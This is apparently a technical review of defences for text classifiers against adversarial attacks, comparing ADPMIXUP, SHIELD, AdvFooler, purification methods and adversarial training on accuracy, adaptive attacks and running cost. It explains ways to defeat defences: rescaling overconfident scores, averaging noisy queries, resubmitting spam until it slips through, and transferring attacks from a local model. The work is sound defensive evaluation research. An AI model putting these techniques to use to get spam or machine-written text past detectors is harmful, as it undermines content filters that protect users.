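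On MRPC, four such RoBERTa models, each trained on a different word-level attack, all labelled exactly 70.0% of DeepWordBug's texts correctly. On clean texts, three of them scored 68.4% and the fourth 68.2%. The models most likely gave nearly every pair the label "same meaning", since 279 of the 408 pairs in MRPC's test set (68.4%) have that label. ADPMIXUP scored between 68.9% and 70.7% on the same attacked texts, compared with 66.3% for no defence, but a program that ignored the text and always answered "same meaning" could apparently have done as well.

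On SST2, BERT trained only on PWWS texts labelled 82.6% of PWWS texts correctly but only 19.3% of clean ones. Guessing between the two labels would get about half right, so the model had learned to give the wrong answer to ordinary sentences. The attack may have caused this. PWWS changes a positive review until a classifier labels it negative, so reversing the apparent sentiment is usually correct in a training set made of such texts.

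That rule works only if the test texts come from the same kind of attack on a similar model. A direct attacker would search against the mixed model, including the reversal, and stop at a text that this model misclassifies. The use of a static test matters even more here, because it leaves in place the pattern that the attack adapter can exploit.

These figures are for whole models trained on attacked texts, but the adapters might have learned something better. Two simple checks would be to count how often each label occurs in the attacked sets and to run the attack adapter alone on clean texts. The gains on other tasks are too varied for a single label to explain them all, and ADPMIXUP's high clean accuracy shows it doesn't reverse the labels of clean texts.

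### Does an attack leave the clean model uncertain?

The entropy rule depends on attacked texts making the clean model unsure, which Nguyen and Le assume but do not test directly. This assumption is reasonable for two labels and a greedy attack, because the attack usually ends with the score near one half.

In the invented restaurant review, the attack ended with a positive score of 0.41. This gives an entropy of 0.68, above the worked example's range of 0.05 to 0.65. The clean adapter's estimate would therefore be zero or slightly below, and the mixture would lean heavily towards the attack adapter, as intended.

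A single replacement can also make the clean adapter confidently wrong. If "amicable" had lowered the positive score to 0.05, the entropy would have been only 0.20 and the clean adapter's estimate 0.75. The clean adapter would have misclassified the text and still supplied most of the weights in the mix. Short texts are most at risk, because one word can carry most of the evidence.

Such confident mistakes do occur. Wang and Lin review work which found that label smoothing, a way of training models to be less certain, reduces overconfident errors on adversarial texts. They also describe badly calibrated models that return extreme scores for nearly everything. Such scores give an attacker little information, but they would also be of little use to ADPMIXUP, since the entropy would be low for both clean and attacked texts.

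In their own partial check, Nguyen and Le used a threshold of 0.4 to pick out attacked texts and missed a quarter of them. A missed text does no harm if the clean adapter labels it correctly, and undefended RoBERTa correctly labeled roughly half of the attacked texts made in advance. Under a direct attack, far fewer of the missed texts would be harmless.

The assumption also gets weaker with more labels. In a task with four labels, a text split evenly between two of them has an entropy of 0.69, but the maximum is 1.39. If clean texts ranged from 0.05 to 1.30, the clean adapter's estimate for that text would be about 0.49, so a successful attack would look only moderately suspicious. None of the five tasks has more than two labels, so they don't include a news classifier like those in the AdvFooler and RTD-Guard experiments.

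The classifier can also be uncertain about texts that no one has attacked. A lukewarm review might have an entropy of 0.50 and receive 70% of the attack adapter, like the text in the worked example. The small change in average clean accuracy suggests that this makes few correct labels wrong, perhaps because the clean model often mislabels such texts anyway. An owner whose customers write many ambiguous texts could benefit from measuring accuracy on those separately.

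### Other small changes to a trained model

Several other defences add or adjust a small part of a model without mixing adapters. PlugAT (2022) trains a small module and keeps the base model frozen. Like a single adapter, it adds one fixed set of weights, which the model uses for every text.

*ProTransformer* (2024) replaces the attention step with a version that needs no training. Ordinary attention takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, and the new version reduces the influence of vectors that don't fit with the rest. The table shows how this affects ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on AG News.

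| | Ordinary ALBERT | With the new attention step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean texts | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| TextFooler | 20.6% | 48.9% |
| TextBugger | 26.1% | 41.8% |
| DeepWordBug | 38.9% | 59.5% |
| PWWS | 35.9% | 63.1% |

The gains are about 16 to 28 points against both misspellings and synonyms, with no loss of clean accuracy. Because the module isn't trained on attacked texts, it doesn't favour known attacks, whereas ADPMIXUP inevitably does. In the experiments with BERT, it gave similar robustness to most methods based on adversarial training. For an owner with access to the model's code, this is a more attractive starting point than training an adapter for every attack, although the model still mislabels more than half of the TextFooler texts.

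Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *I-GUARD*, change existing weights instead of adding new ones. They use interpretability methods, which trace a model's output back to parts of the model, to find the small fraction of parameters most responsible for mistakes on attacked texts. They then fine-tune only those parameters, aiming to balance performance on original and attacked texts. The base model isn't strictly frozen, so an owner who wants to undo the change has to keep a copy of the old weights.

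Mixtures of adapters have been used for longer outside security, usually with one adapter for each subject area. *Generalizability of Mixture of Domain-Specific Adapters* (2024), by ADPMIXUP's creators Nguyen and Le, examines how well such mixtures work on new examples from the areas the adapters already cover. The same issue arises when an owner adds a tenth attack adapter to nine others. Nguyen and Le's robustness experiments cover only three known attacks, so they give little guidance on whether adding many more adapters would keep improving results or cause the adapters to interfere with each other.

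## Do the gains survive an attacker who knows the defence?

TextFooler, DeepWordBug and the other standard attacks are designed for ordinary classifiers. They read each score once and treat it as accurate. An attacker who knows that a classifier adds noise, or reports its confidence on an unusual scale, can adjust the attack to account for it. Security researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack.

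An attack on a text can fail because no permitted change would alter the label, or because the search misses one that would. Accuracy under attack counts both cases the same way, but a better search could succeed only in the second.

Suppose an evaluator takes 100 correctly classified reviews of eight words each, with three synonyms per word, and tries all 65,535 altered versions of every review. For 80 reviews, at least one version changes the label. A greedy attack finds such a version for 70 of them, so accuracy under attack is 30%. The classifier's owner then adds a defence that misleads the search, and the same attack succeeds on only 30 reviews. Accuracy under attack rises to 70%, although 80 reviews still have a version that changes the label.

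Testing every altered version of a text is practical only when the text and its synonym lists are short, and a certificate guarantees robustness only against very small changes. In other cases, the evaluator can give the attacker the information that the defence hides, leave the classifier's labels unchanged, and run the attack again. If accuracy under attack falls to the base model's level, the defence was only making altered texts harder to find. This test is especially important for SHIELD and AdvFooler, which are designed to disrupt the attacker's search.

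### How extreme confidence hides the signal

A classifier can disrupt an attacker's search without any randomness if its confidence scores are far too high. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied badly calibrated classifiers, whose confidence scores don't match how often their predictions are correct.

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. Softmax then turns the logits into confidence scores. Dividing the logits by a temperature *T* beforehand changes the confidence:

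$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

A value of *T* below 1 makes the classifier more confident, and a value above 1 makes it less confident. The label with the largest logit stays the same at any temperature, so the classifier's predictions don't change. (SHIELD's temperature is a different setting, which controls how unequally the heads share the weight.)

The next table applies a temperature of 0.05 to the invented restaurant review.

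| Text submitted | "Positive", *T* = 1 | "Positive", *T* = 0.05 | "Negative", *T* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original review | 0.96 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| without "pasta" | 0.95 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| without "waiter" | 0.94 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| without "friendly" | 0.78 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| without "delicious" | 0.61 | 0.99987 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The first four scores for "positive" are so close to 1 that they round to 1 in the 32-bit numbers that most classifiers use. The attacker still finds "delicious", but "friendly" now ties with "pasta" and "waiter", so the attacker has to guess which word to choose next. In a text with no single decisive word, every word could tie.

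Raina and colleagues measured this effect by ranking the words of each text twice, once with scores from an ordinary model and once with scores from an overconfident version of it. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They attributed the low correlation to a noisy signal. With two labels, changing the temperature can't reverse the order of two scores in exact arithmetic, so ties from rounding probably explain much of the disorder in TextFooler's ranking.

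The tiny scores for "negative" in the last column of the table still rank the words correctly, so an attacker could recover the order by comparing the scores' logarithms. This works only if the service returns such small numbers, so rounding every score to four decimals would block it.

### Accuracy before and after rescaling

Raina and colleagues ran their main experiments on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, using the film-review sentences of MR. They deliberately made one ordinary model overconfident by lowering its temperature. Other models became overconfident by accident because they were trained with gradient normalisation, which gives every weight update the same length. Gradient normalisation raised the ordinary model's average confidence from about 97% to almost 100%.

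To remove the effect, the attacker chooses the temperature at which the scores best fit a set of correctly labelled texts. The attacker then runs the search with the rescaled scores and submits the finished texts to the original model. Any text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original, because both assign the same labels.

The table gives accuracy before and after rescaling. PGD is a form of adversarial training that shifts word vectors, and DDi-AT is a variant that uses a different rule to update the weights.

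| Model | Clean | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% | 31.4% |
| Ordinary, lower temperature | 89.0% | 54.4% → 17.8% | 59.3% → 20.5% | 65.6% → 21.6% | 37.7% → 31.4% |
| Ordinary, gradient normalisation | 88.6% | 47.2% → 18.8% | 53.0% → 21.4% | 59.1% → 21.1% | 33.7% → 32.4% |
| PGD, gradient normalisation | 88.6% | 58.0% → 17.7% | 64.5% → 25.2% | 67.0% → 25.7% | 39.9% → 33.7% |
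| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% → 18.4% | 61.1% → 23.1% | 66.7% → 22.9% | 39.2% → 31.8% |

The clearest case is the model in the second row, which gives every text the same label as the ordinary model and so can't be any more robust. Its accuracy under TextFooler still tripled, but rescaling removed the whole gain. PGD kept about 5 points of its gain under PWWS and DeepWordBug, which suggests that a small part of its improvement was real.

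Rescaling doesn't lower every defence's results. When Raina and colleagues trained with PGD but without gradient normalisation, accuracy under TextFooler was 19.9% both before and after rescaling. That was only 2 points higher than the ordinary model's accuracy, but the gain didn't depend on hidden scores.

Very low confidence also disrupts an attack's search, though less. A model whose confidence averaged 50.00007% kept 32.2% accuracy under DeepWordBug. Fitting the temperature to labelled texts barely helped the attacker here, but trying many temperatures and keeping the one that worked best for attacks lowered accuracy to 22.0%.

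On AG News, lowering the temperature raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%. BERT reached about the same accuracy with MaskPure (84.0%, scores hidden) or DiffuseDef (84.5%). Accuracy of 84% under a standard attack is therefore weak evidence by itself, since a change that protects no text can produce it. The models and settings differ, though, and the match doesn't mean that purification does nothing. When MaskPure hides its scores, it returns 1 for the winning label and 0 for the rest, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to zero.

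Raina and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the logits, which most services don't return. A service could therefore keep some practical protection by rounding its scores. Evaluators can always read the logits of their own models, so lack of access is no reason for them to skip the test.

### A gain that survives rescaling

Raina and colleagues also used temperature to make a model more robust. They divided the logits by 200 during training, which makes the labels' probabilities nearly equal. To reduce its error, the model then has to learn logits that are much further apart.

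Raina and colleagues measured the results after rescaling. With gradient normalisation, the ordinary model's accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler, from 21.4% to 31.5% under PWWS and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug. Clean accuracy fell by 1 point. Rescaling would have cancelled a uniform stretching of the logits, so the model must also respond differently to changed words. They leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

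They report further gains from combining the method with FreeLB and with training on DeepWordBug's texts. The comparison figures for those two are identical, to two decimal places, to the figures for models trained without gradient normalisation, so some of the difference may come from the normalisation.

The method trains the whole model, so it doesn't suit an owner who wants to keep the base model frozen. It adds 8 to 14 points under these three attacks, far less than the 37 to 45 points that lowering the temperature only appeared to add.

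### Could SHIELD's weighting have the same effect?

SHIELD's formula can change how confident the classifier is. It multiplies each head's scores by the gate's value *w*, which it does not limit, and divides by the number of heads. When the gate gives nearly the whole share to one of five heads, this is the same as using a temperature of 5/*w*. For example, a head with scores of 2.0 and 0.5 is 82% confident on its own. Its confidence falls to 57% with a *w* of 1 and rises to 99.8% with a *w* of 20.

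Training can offset this, because the heads can learn larger or smaller scores. So the formula doesn't determine whether a trained SHIELD model is overconfident, underconfident or neither.

Nobody appears to have tested this. In their main experiments, Le and colleagues ran standard attacks on SHIELD's unmodified scores, and Raina and colleagues did not test SHIELD. Part of SHIELD's gain could therefore come from the scale of its scores, in addition to its noise and its different heads.

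A single temperature might not be enough for the test, since *w* differs between texts and between heads. An evaluator who owns the model can do better by calculating SHIELD's average answer without noise and using it to guide the attack's search. One pass through the frozen model gives the scores and *w* values of all five heads. Under the published formula, at a low SHIELD temperature, each head's chance of being selected is its share in softmax(*w*). The average answer is the sum of the heads' confidence scores, weighted by those chances.

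### Averaging out the noise

Under the published formula, SHIELD's noise makes the answers to the same text vary, so an attacker who repeats a query and averages the results gets a better estimate than any single answer gives. Le and colleagues argue instead that repeating a query gives the attacker no new information, because the *w* values stay the same for the same text and the noise doesn't change the ranking of the heads.

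Averaging *n* independent answers divides the standard deviation of the noise by √*n*. Suppose two words differ in importance by 0.05 and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.04. With 25 repeats, the standard deviation falls to 0.04/5 = 0.008 for each average and is 0.011 for the difference between the two averages. The words are then ranked wrongly only if the error in that difference exceeds four standard deviations.

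| Queries per altered text | Noise in each average | Chance of ranking the two words wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.020 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.3% |
| 25 | 0.008 | 0.0005% |

Achieving this certainty by repeating every query takes 25 times as many queries, which is wasteful. For a 40-word text, the attacker could query each shortened text once, then query the five that look most important another 24 times each. That takes 40 + 5 × 24 = 160 queries instead of 1,000.

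SHIELD's noise can be much larger than 0.04. In the worked example with three heads, the score was about 0.73, 0.40 or 0.51 depending on the head selected, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.14. Reducing that to 0.008 would take about 300 repeats. When the heads disagree strongly, an attacker therefore needs many more repeats to average out the noise, but random errors also become more common.

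### AdvFooler against an attacker who averages

Hoang and colleagues concede that AdvFooler leaves the average importance score nearly unchanged. They list attackers who repeat queries as a limitation for future study, but their appendix contains a first test. They modify TextBugger and TextFooler so that each step uses several noisy answers instead of one. The table gives BERT's accuracy, first with the usual cap of 50 queries per token and then with ten times that cap.

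| Dataset and attack | No defence | AdvFooler, ordinary attack | AdvFooler, averaging, usual cap | AdvFooler, averaging, higher cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextBugger | 35.2% | 50.1% | 72.2% | 40.5% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 36.8% | 50.1% | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| IMDB, TextBugger | 9.2% | 42.4% | 59.5% | 38.6% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 11.9% | 49.1% | 59.7% | 41.2% |

Under the usual query cap, averaging over repeated queries made the attacks much less effective, because they ran out of queries before they finished. An AG News item has about 38 words, so its cap is roughly 2,000 queries. TextFooler used 701 queries on average against AdvFooler, and repeating each one five times would take about 3,500.

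With the higher cap, about two thirds of AdvFooler's gain on AG News disappeared. On IMDB, only 11% of the gain disappeared under TextBugger and 21% under TextFooler. The last row's starting figure of 49.1% comes from the main results. The appendix gives 40.7%, which would mean that averaging didn't help at all. This is probably a copying error, because 40.7% is the main result for BERT-Attack.

Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging has limited practicality and effectiveness, which is reasonable for a service that can enforce the usual query cap. But their test doesn't show how much protection would remain against an attacker who made even more queries, or one who repeated only the close comparisons. The IMDB results could mean that noise makes the average prediction itself more robust on long reviews, or that the higher cap was still too low.

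### Submitting the same text again

An attacker can also exploit the randomness without estimating anything, by submitting the same message repeatedly. If a classifier mislabels a spam message on 10% of independent calls, the chance that it labels all 20 submissions correctly is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 88%.

Standard tests can count such a message as safe. Hoang and colleagues submitted each text from a label-only attack on AdvFooler five times and used the most frequent label. By this measure, accuracy rose from 58.3% without a defence to 85.7% with the most noise. The check keeps chance errors from counting as successful attacks, but it would count the spam message above as correctly classified more than 99% of the time.

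Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that defences against attackers with full access to a model should avoid randomness where possible. They report that random defences can be less secure in use than fixed versions of them. They also found that removing the randomness makes a defence easier to evaluate and doesn't weaken one that is truly robust. Their argument concerns attackers who have the weights, but submitting an input repeatedly to a random defence also raises an outsider's chance of success.

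An operator could make the noise depend on the text and a secret key, so that resubmitting the same message always gave the same answer. The attacker could still get new noise by adding a space or a full stop, so the program would have to ignore such trivial differences when choosing the noise.

### What query limits can stop

The usual reply to the averaging attack is that queries cost money and a service can limit them. Le and colleagues make this argument for SHIELD. At 701 queries per news item, repeating every query 25 times would take about 17,500 queries for one text. Raina and colleagues add that many similar queries are more likely to attract attention. Fitting a temperature, however, needs only ordinary texts, which look harmless.

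How much the number of queries deters an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to post one abusive comment is unlikely to send 17,500 queries. A spammer might, because one successful message can go to a million recipients. A query limit strict enough to stop averaging does little against repeated submission, which took only 20 queries in the example.

Query limits also protect an undefended classifier. To measure how much protection the noise adds, an evaluator should compare the defended and undefended classifiers under the same query cap and let the attacker choose whether to average out the noise. Under the usual cap on AG News, a sensible attacker would not average, so AdvFooler's accuracy is 50.1%, not the 72.2% it reaches against averaging.

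### Texts prepared on another model

In a transferred attack, the attacker searches against a different model and submits only the finished texts, which can avoid query limits. Raina and colleagues tried this on DDi-AT, one of the overconfident models, with texts they had prepared on the ordinary model.

| Attack on DDi-AT | Direct | Transferred from the ordinary model | Direct, after rescaling |
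|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.5% | 52.5% | 18.4% |
| PWWS | 61.1% | 50.0% | 23.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 66.7% | 48.5% | 22.9% |
| BAE | 39.2% | 48.9% | 31.8% |

Under three of the four attacks, the transferred texts fooled DDi-AT more often than texts made by querying it directly. A direct attacker has more information and should normally do better, so this result suggests that the direct search failed. But resisting transferred texts doesn't prove robustness. After rescaling, the direct attack was much stronger than both the transferred texts and the original direct attack.

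AdvFooler also lost part of its gain when Hoang and colleagues prepared the attack texts on the model without noise and then submitted them to the defended model. They used HotFlip, an attack that chooses words using the model's weights. On AG News, BERT's accuracy under HotFlip was 37.7% without a defence, 60.8% with AdvFooler, and 48.3% with AdvFooler when the texts were prepared without noise. On IMDB, the corresponding figures were 59.3%, 84.4% and 77.3%.

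This is a particular risk for defences that leave the base model unchanged. If the owner added noise to a public classifier, an attacker can download the same classifier and search it for adversarial inputs without the noise, a query limit or the owner's knowledge. An owner who trained the base model privately is less exposed, because the attacker has to build a substitute, which may make different mistakes.

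Le and colleagues designed SHIELD to resist direct attacks, not transferred ones. They suggest that it could also resist transferred texts if the base model's layers were trained along with the heads, but SHIELD needs little computation because the base model stays frozen, and this change would give that up. The ADPMIXUP experiments used only texts made in advance, so they did not test it against direct attacks.

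### Purification and attacks through the purifier

Alotaibi and Ahmed's June 2026 survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, covers defences that purify text by adding and removing noise or masks, including DiffuseDef, MaskPure and the masking method of Li, Song and Qiu. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that nobody had yet attacked such a defence by calculating gradients through the purifier, an important test that researchers have already run on image purifiers. The survey is a narrative review, so it could have missed a test, but they screened 154 papers and treat the gap as one of their findings.

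Such an attacker has the weights of both the purifier and the classifier. The attacker calculates how a small change to the input would affect the classifier's score after purification, and looks for changes that the purifier won't remove. DiffuseDef should be the easier target, because its denoiser works on vectors and gradients can pass through it. MaskPure and the method of Li, Song and Qiu choose whole words to fill the masks, so the attacker would have to approximate the effect of each choice.

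An outsider without the weights couldn't run this attack, so the gap doesn't invalidate the published results against black-box attacks. In a simpler test that still fits the black-box setting, the attacker could query the purified classifier many times with each text, average the scores, and rescale them if necessary. MaskPure kept 53.5% accuracy under TextFooler when it returned average scores, but the attack in that experiment didn't account for the random masks. An attack that did could push accuracy lower.

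## Robustness and cost compared with full retraining

Retraining a classifier takes a lot of computation once, but the retrained classifier usually runs as fast as before. Many defences that avoid retraining add computation for every text. The table compares what each defence requires. "Outputs only" means that someone could use the defence with another company's classifier without seeing its weights.

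| Defence | What the owner trains | Attacked texts needed | Access to the classifier | Running cost | Changes tested | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD | last layer | to tune one setting | all layers | one pass, five small heads | characters, words, sentences | no |
| AdvFooler | nothing | to choose where to add noise | code that runs the layers | 3% more | characters, words, paraphrases | repeated queries |
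| RanMASK | whole classifier | no | weights | 23 times as much | characters, words, paraphrases | certificate |
| SAFER | top layer (BERT) | no | weights | 24 times as much | characters, words | certificate for listed synonyms |
| CERT-ED | whole classifier | no | weights | one pass per copy | characters, words, paraphrases | certificate |
| Sample Shielding | nothing | no | outputs only | one pass per sample | characters, words | attacker with a local copy |
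| ATINTER | separate rewriter | yes | outputs only | one rewriting per text | characters, words | no |
| MaskPure | separate mask filler | no | outputs only | 11 fillings, 11 passes | characters, words | no |
| DiffuseDef | whole classifier, then denoiser | no | all layers | one pass, small denoiser | characters, words | no |
| RTD-Guard | nothing | no | outputs only | 4 times as much | words | no |
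| ADPMIXUP | one adapter per attack | yes | all layers | grows with known attacks | characters, words | no |
| Adversarial training | whole classifier | yes, or shifted word vectors | weights | usually none | depends on the study | rescaled scores |

A certificate holds even if the attacker knows the defence, but it covers only changes within its limit. Four of the defences can be used without access to the classifier's internals, but none of them has a certificate or a full adaptive test.

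### Which scores can be compared

Published results vary widely even for undefended models. Under TextFooler, plain BERT's accuracy on AG News is 10.2% in the DiffuseDef experiments, 16.5% in those on MaskPure, 19.4% in those on GPT-3.5 and 36.8% in those by Hoang and colleagues. This spread of almost 27 points is larger than many of the gains that defences achieve, and since none of these models had a defence, it comes from differences in the test or in the trained copy of BERT.

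Several published figures don't measure the same thing at all:

- ADPMIXUP's accuracy comes from texts made in advance, while SHIELD, AdvFooler and ATINTER faced attackers who queried the defended system.
- RTD-Guard's 97% to 100% on AG News is the share of attacks it detected, not the share of texts it classified correctly.
- Hoang and colleagues allowed 50 queries per token and limited the share of changed words, while Gupta and colleagues set no limit on queries.
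- The highest figures for RanMASK, SAFER and MaskPure come from versions that hide the underlying scores, which AdvFooler returns.

Comparisons within one experiment are safer, but their results can't always be combined. AdvFooler and SAFER performed about equally on IMDB in one set of experiments, and ATINTER clearly beat SAFER in another. This doesn't show that ATINTER would beat AdvFooler, because the second set of experiments used different datasets and ran SAFER with fewer synonyms.

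### Measured running costs

Hoang and colleagues timed eight versions of BERT on the IMDB test set of 25,000 reviews, cutting each review to at most 256 tokens. The last column gives the average extra time per review.

| Version of BERT | Time for the test set | Extra time per review |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75 s | – |
| FreeLB or InfoBERT | 75 s | none |
| AdvFooler | 77 s | 0.08 ms |
| ASCC | 90 s | 0.6 ms |
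| TMD | 100 s | 1 ms |
| RanMASK | 1,752 s | 67 ms |
| SAFER | 1,772 s | 68 ms |

ASCC is a form of adversarial training that uses mixtures of synonyms' word vectors. Hoang and colleagues write that it adds nothing to the running time, but they measured a 20% increase.

SAFER takes 23 times as long as AdvFooler, yet its accuracy on IMDB under the TextFooler attack is only 1.4 points higher. Its main advantages over AdvFooler are a certificate of robustness to substitutions of listed synonyms, and a vote that averages out most of the randomness an attacker could exploit by resubmitting a text.

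Certifying a text takes far more computation than these times indicate. RanMASK and SAFER each use 5,000 copies of a text to certify it. BERT takes 3 milliseconds per review, so certifying one review would take 15 seconds, and certifying the whole test set would take about 104 hours. A service would probably certify only a sample of texts to check its classifier, and classify everyday texts by a vote over fewer copies.

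A graphics card can process many copies of one text at the same time, so a service with spare capacity might do the extra computation and still answer a single customer almost as quickly as before, but a busy service would need more cards.

Other measurements are harder to compare with these. Zhu and colleagues timed RTD-Guard on short news items instead of film reviews, and Gupta and colleagues gave a time for SHIELD without one for plain BERT.

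### ADPMIXUP's cost as known attacks increase

With *m* known attacks, ADPMIXUP needs *m* + 2 passes for each text: one for each attack adapter, one for the clean adapter and one for the mixed model. *ADAPTERS MIXUP* (Nguyen and Le, 2024), another version of the ADPMIXUP paper, proposes treating a text as clean and skipping the remaining passes if the clean adapter's estimate of *β* is high enough.

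In a test on 1,000 texts, 15% of which were attacks, the shortcut missed a quarter of the attacks, and overall accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.6%. But at most about 30% of texts needed all the adapters. If the other 70% take one pass each, the average is 0.7 + 0.3(*m* + 2) passes per text.

| Known attacks | Passes without the shortcut | Average passes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.2 |
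| 10 | 12 | 4.3 |

Nguyen and Le claim that, with up to three known attacks, the shortcut brings the amount of computation close to that of an ordinary classifier or even below it. But they don't count the first pass, which every text needs. The average can't fall below one pass per text, and with three attacks it is more than two.

They also expect the cost to fall if attacks make up less than 15% of texts, but it would fall only a little. The shortcut caught three quarters of the attacks, or about 11% of all texts. If 30% of texts went through every adapter, the other 19% were clean texts wrongly flagged as attacks, or 22% of all clean texts. Even with no attacks, about 22% of texts would still go through every adapter.

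The reduction in training is clearer. Suppose an owner learns of five attacks, one after another, and each produces as many attacked texts as there are clean ones. Adversarial training starts again after each attack, first on two sets of texts, then three, and so on up to six, for a total of 20. Adapters need one run on the clean texts and one for each attack, so six in total. Nguyen and Le describe the training required as roughly constant, but this understates it, because training each new adapter still involves running its texts through the frozen model.

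### What adversarial training costs and gains

Wang and Lin compared seven existing defences that change how a model is trained. They attacked every text in each test set, whereas many earlier studies used samples. Three of the defences (PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT) are forms of adversarial training that shift word vectors. Two use label smoothing, and another, TTSO, is Raina and colleagues' method of training at a high temperature.

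The table gives training times for RoBERTa on three datasets, relative to normal training. The other columns show the change in accuracy under TextFooler, averaged over four datasets (SST2, MR, MRPC and SciTail). In SciTail, the model judges whether one sentence supports another.

| Training method | Training time | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.1 to 10.2 times | 0.0 points | +6.1 points |
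| FreeLB | 2.2 to 3.1 times | −0.2 | +4.1 |
| TAVAT | 2.6 to 4.2 times | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| Label smoothing | 1.1 times | +6.0 | +5.7 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 1.1 to 1.2 times | +8.0 | +6.5 |
| TTSO | 1.0 to 1.1 times | +30.6 | +28.3 |

PGD is slow because it searches for a harmful shift in several steps before every update. Wang and Lin used five steps, each with its own gradient calculation. The update itself needs one more, so training should take about six times as long as it would without PGD. For RoBERTa, the extra computation brought no benefit on average.

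Hoang and colleagues found much larger gains from FreeLB. Under TextFooler, it raised BERT's accuracy by 13 points on AG News and 17 on IMDB. Their texts were longer and their attacker could change only a limited share of the words, and both differences could turn a modest improvement in the model into a larger gain in accuracy. The benefit of adversarial training evidently depends heavily on the task and on how freely the attacker can change the text.

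Extreme confidence scores may account for much of TTSO's gains, which are very large for so little training. Wang and Lin divided the logits by 10 during training, which can leave the finished model overconfident, and they don't describe rescaling its scores before the attacks. For DeBERTa on MR, they report that TTSO raised accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8%. Raina and colleagues, who did rescale the scores, measured a gain of only 8 points for the same kind of model on the same dataset. They used a different training temperature, so the difference doesn't prove that overconfidence inflated the larger gain, but it is safer to plan on the smaller one.

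Wang and Lin also propose a variant, TTSO++, that adds half of the prediction's entropy to the temperature. With two labels, entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature varies only between 10 and about 10.35. TTSO++ usually scored 1 to 4 points higher than TTSO under TextFooler. This small change in temperature may not have caused the gain, since two training runs of the same method can differ by as much.

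### When clean accuracy matters more

Adversarial training on the output of real attacks can also lower accuracy on clean texts. Suppose it lowers accuracy on clean texts by *c* points and raises accuracy on attacked texts by *g* points. Overall accuracy then improves only if the share of attacked texts exceeds *c* / (*c* + *g*).

Nguyen and Le trained models on three word-level attacks and tested them on a fourth. The table compares the results with those for models trained only on clean texts.

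| Model and method | Clean texts | Attacked texts | Share of attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, adversarial training | −5.6 points | +14.3 points | 28% |
| RoBERTa, ADPMIXUP | −0.1 | +19.4 | 0.5% |
| BERT, adversarial training | −6.2 | +9.4 | 40% |
| BERT, ADPMIXUP | −0.4 | +13.6 | 3% |

Few services face attacks on 28% of their texts, let alone 40%. Retraining could still make sense where a missed attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake. For example, if missing one attack is as bad as mislabelling 20 unattacked texts, RoBERTa's threshold falls from 28% to about 2%. The attacked texts in this test were made in advance, so both methods might gain less against someone attacking the model directly, and the thresholds might be higher.

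### How well retraining carries over to unseen attacks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, tested defences against a much wider range of changes, covering 16 kinds. They studied detectors of machine-written text, where the attacker changes a text until the detector classifies it as human-written. Ten of the changes, such as edits, paraphrases, emoji and mixtures of languages, don't depend on the detector's output. The other six are attacks that search for the detector's weaknesses.

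GREATER trains an attacker and a detector together. The attacker, GREATER-A, uses a separate open model to estimate which words matter most, replaces them in order of importance, and then restores any word it didn't need to change. The detector, GREATER-D, trains on the resulting texts in the same step, so its training examples get harder as the attacker improves.

The table gives attack success rates for some of the defences, so lower is better. All the detectors use XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual version of RoBERTa.

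| Defence | Edits | Paraphrases | TextFooler | GREATER-A | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 70.6% | 72.3% | 96.6% | 45.2% |
| Training on edits | 4.6% | 54.7% | 70.8% | 87.1% | 37.5% |
| Training on paraphrases | 32.3% | 6.3% | 70.0% | 84.3% | 35.9% |
| TAVAT | 37.5% | 65.9% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 48.3% |
| RanMASK | 17.0% | 40.2% | 17.4% | 63.6% | 18.9% |
| CERT-ED | 16.7% | 32.1% | 11.1% | 62.2% | 15.7% |
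| GREATER-D | 8.9% | 3.5% | 6.1% | 46.1% | 5.5% |

Training a detector on one kind of change protected it very well against that kind but little against the others. A detector trained on edits let through only 4.6% of edited texts, but 54.7% of paraphrased ones. Neither this detector nor the one trained on paraphrases resisted TextFooler much better than an undefended detector. Training with TAVAT made TextFooler more successful.

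RanMASK and CERT-ED carried over better, although neither trains on attacked texts. Random masking and deletion may force a detector to use evidence from the whole text, which would help even against paraphrases that the two methods' certificates don't cover. Their results against TextFooler are harder to interpret, because voting can also hide the scores the attack depends on.

GREATER-D had the lowest average, at 5.53%, but the reported comparison understates its lead. Li and colleagues describe this average as 0.67 points better than that of the best existing defence, OUTFOX, at 6.20%. However, OUTFOX was tested only on changes made without searching against the detector. On those same changes, GREATER-D averaged 1.78%, more than 4 points lower than OUTFOX. Among the defences that went through every test, CERT-ED came closest to GREATER-D, with an average 10 points higher.

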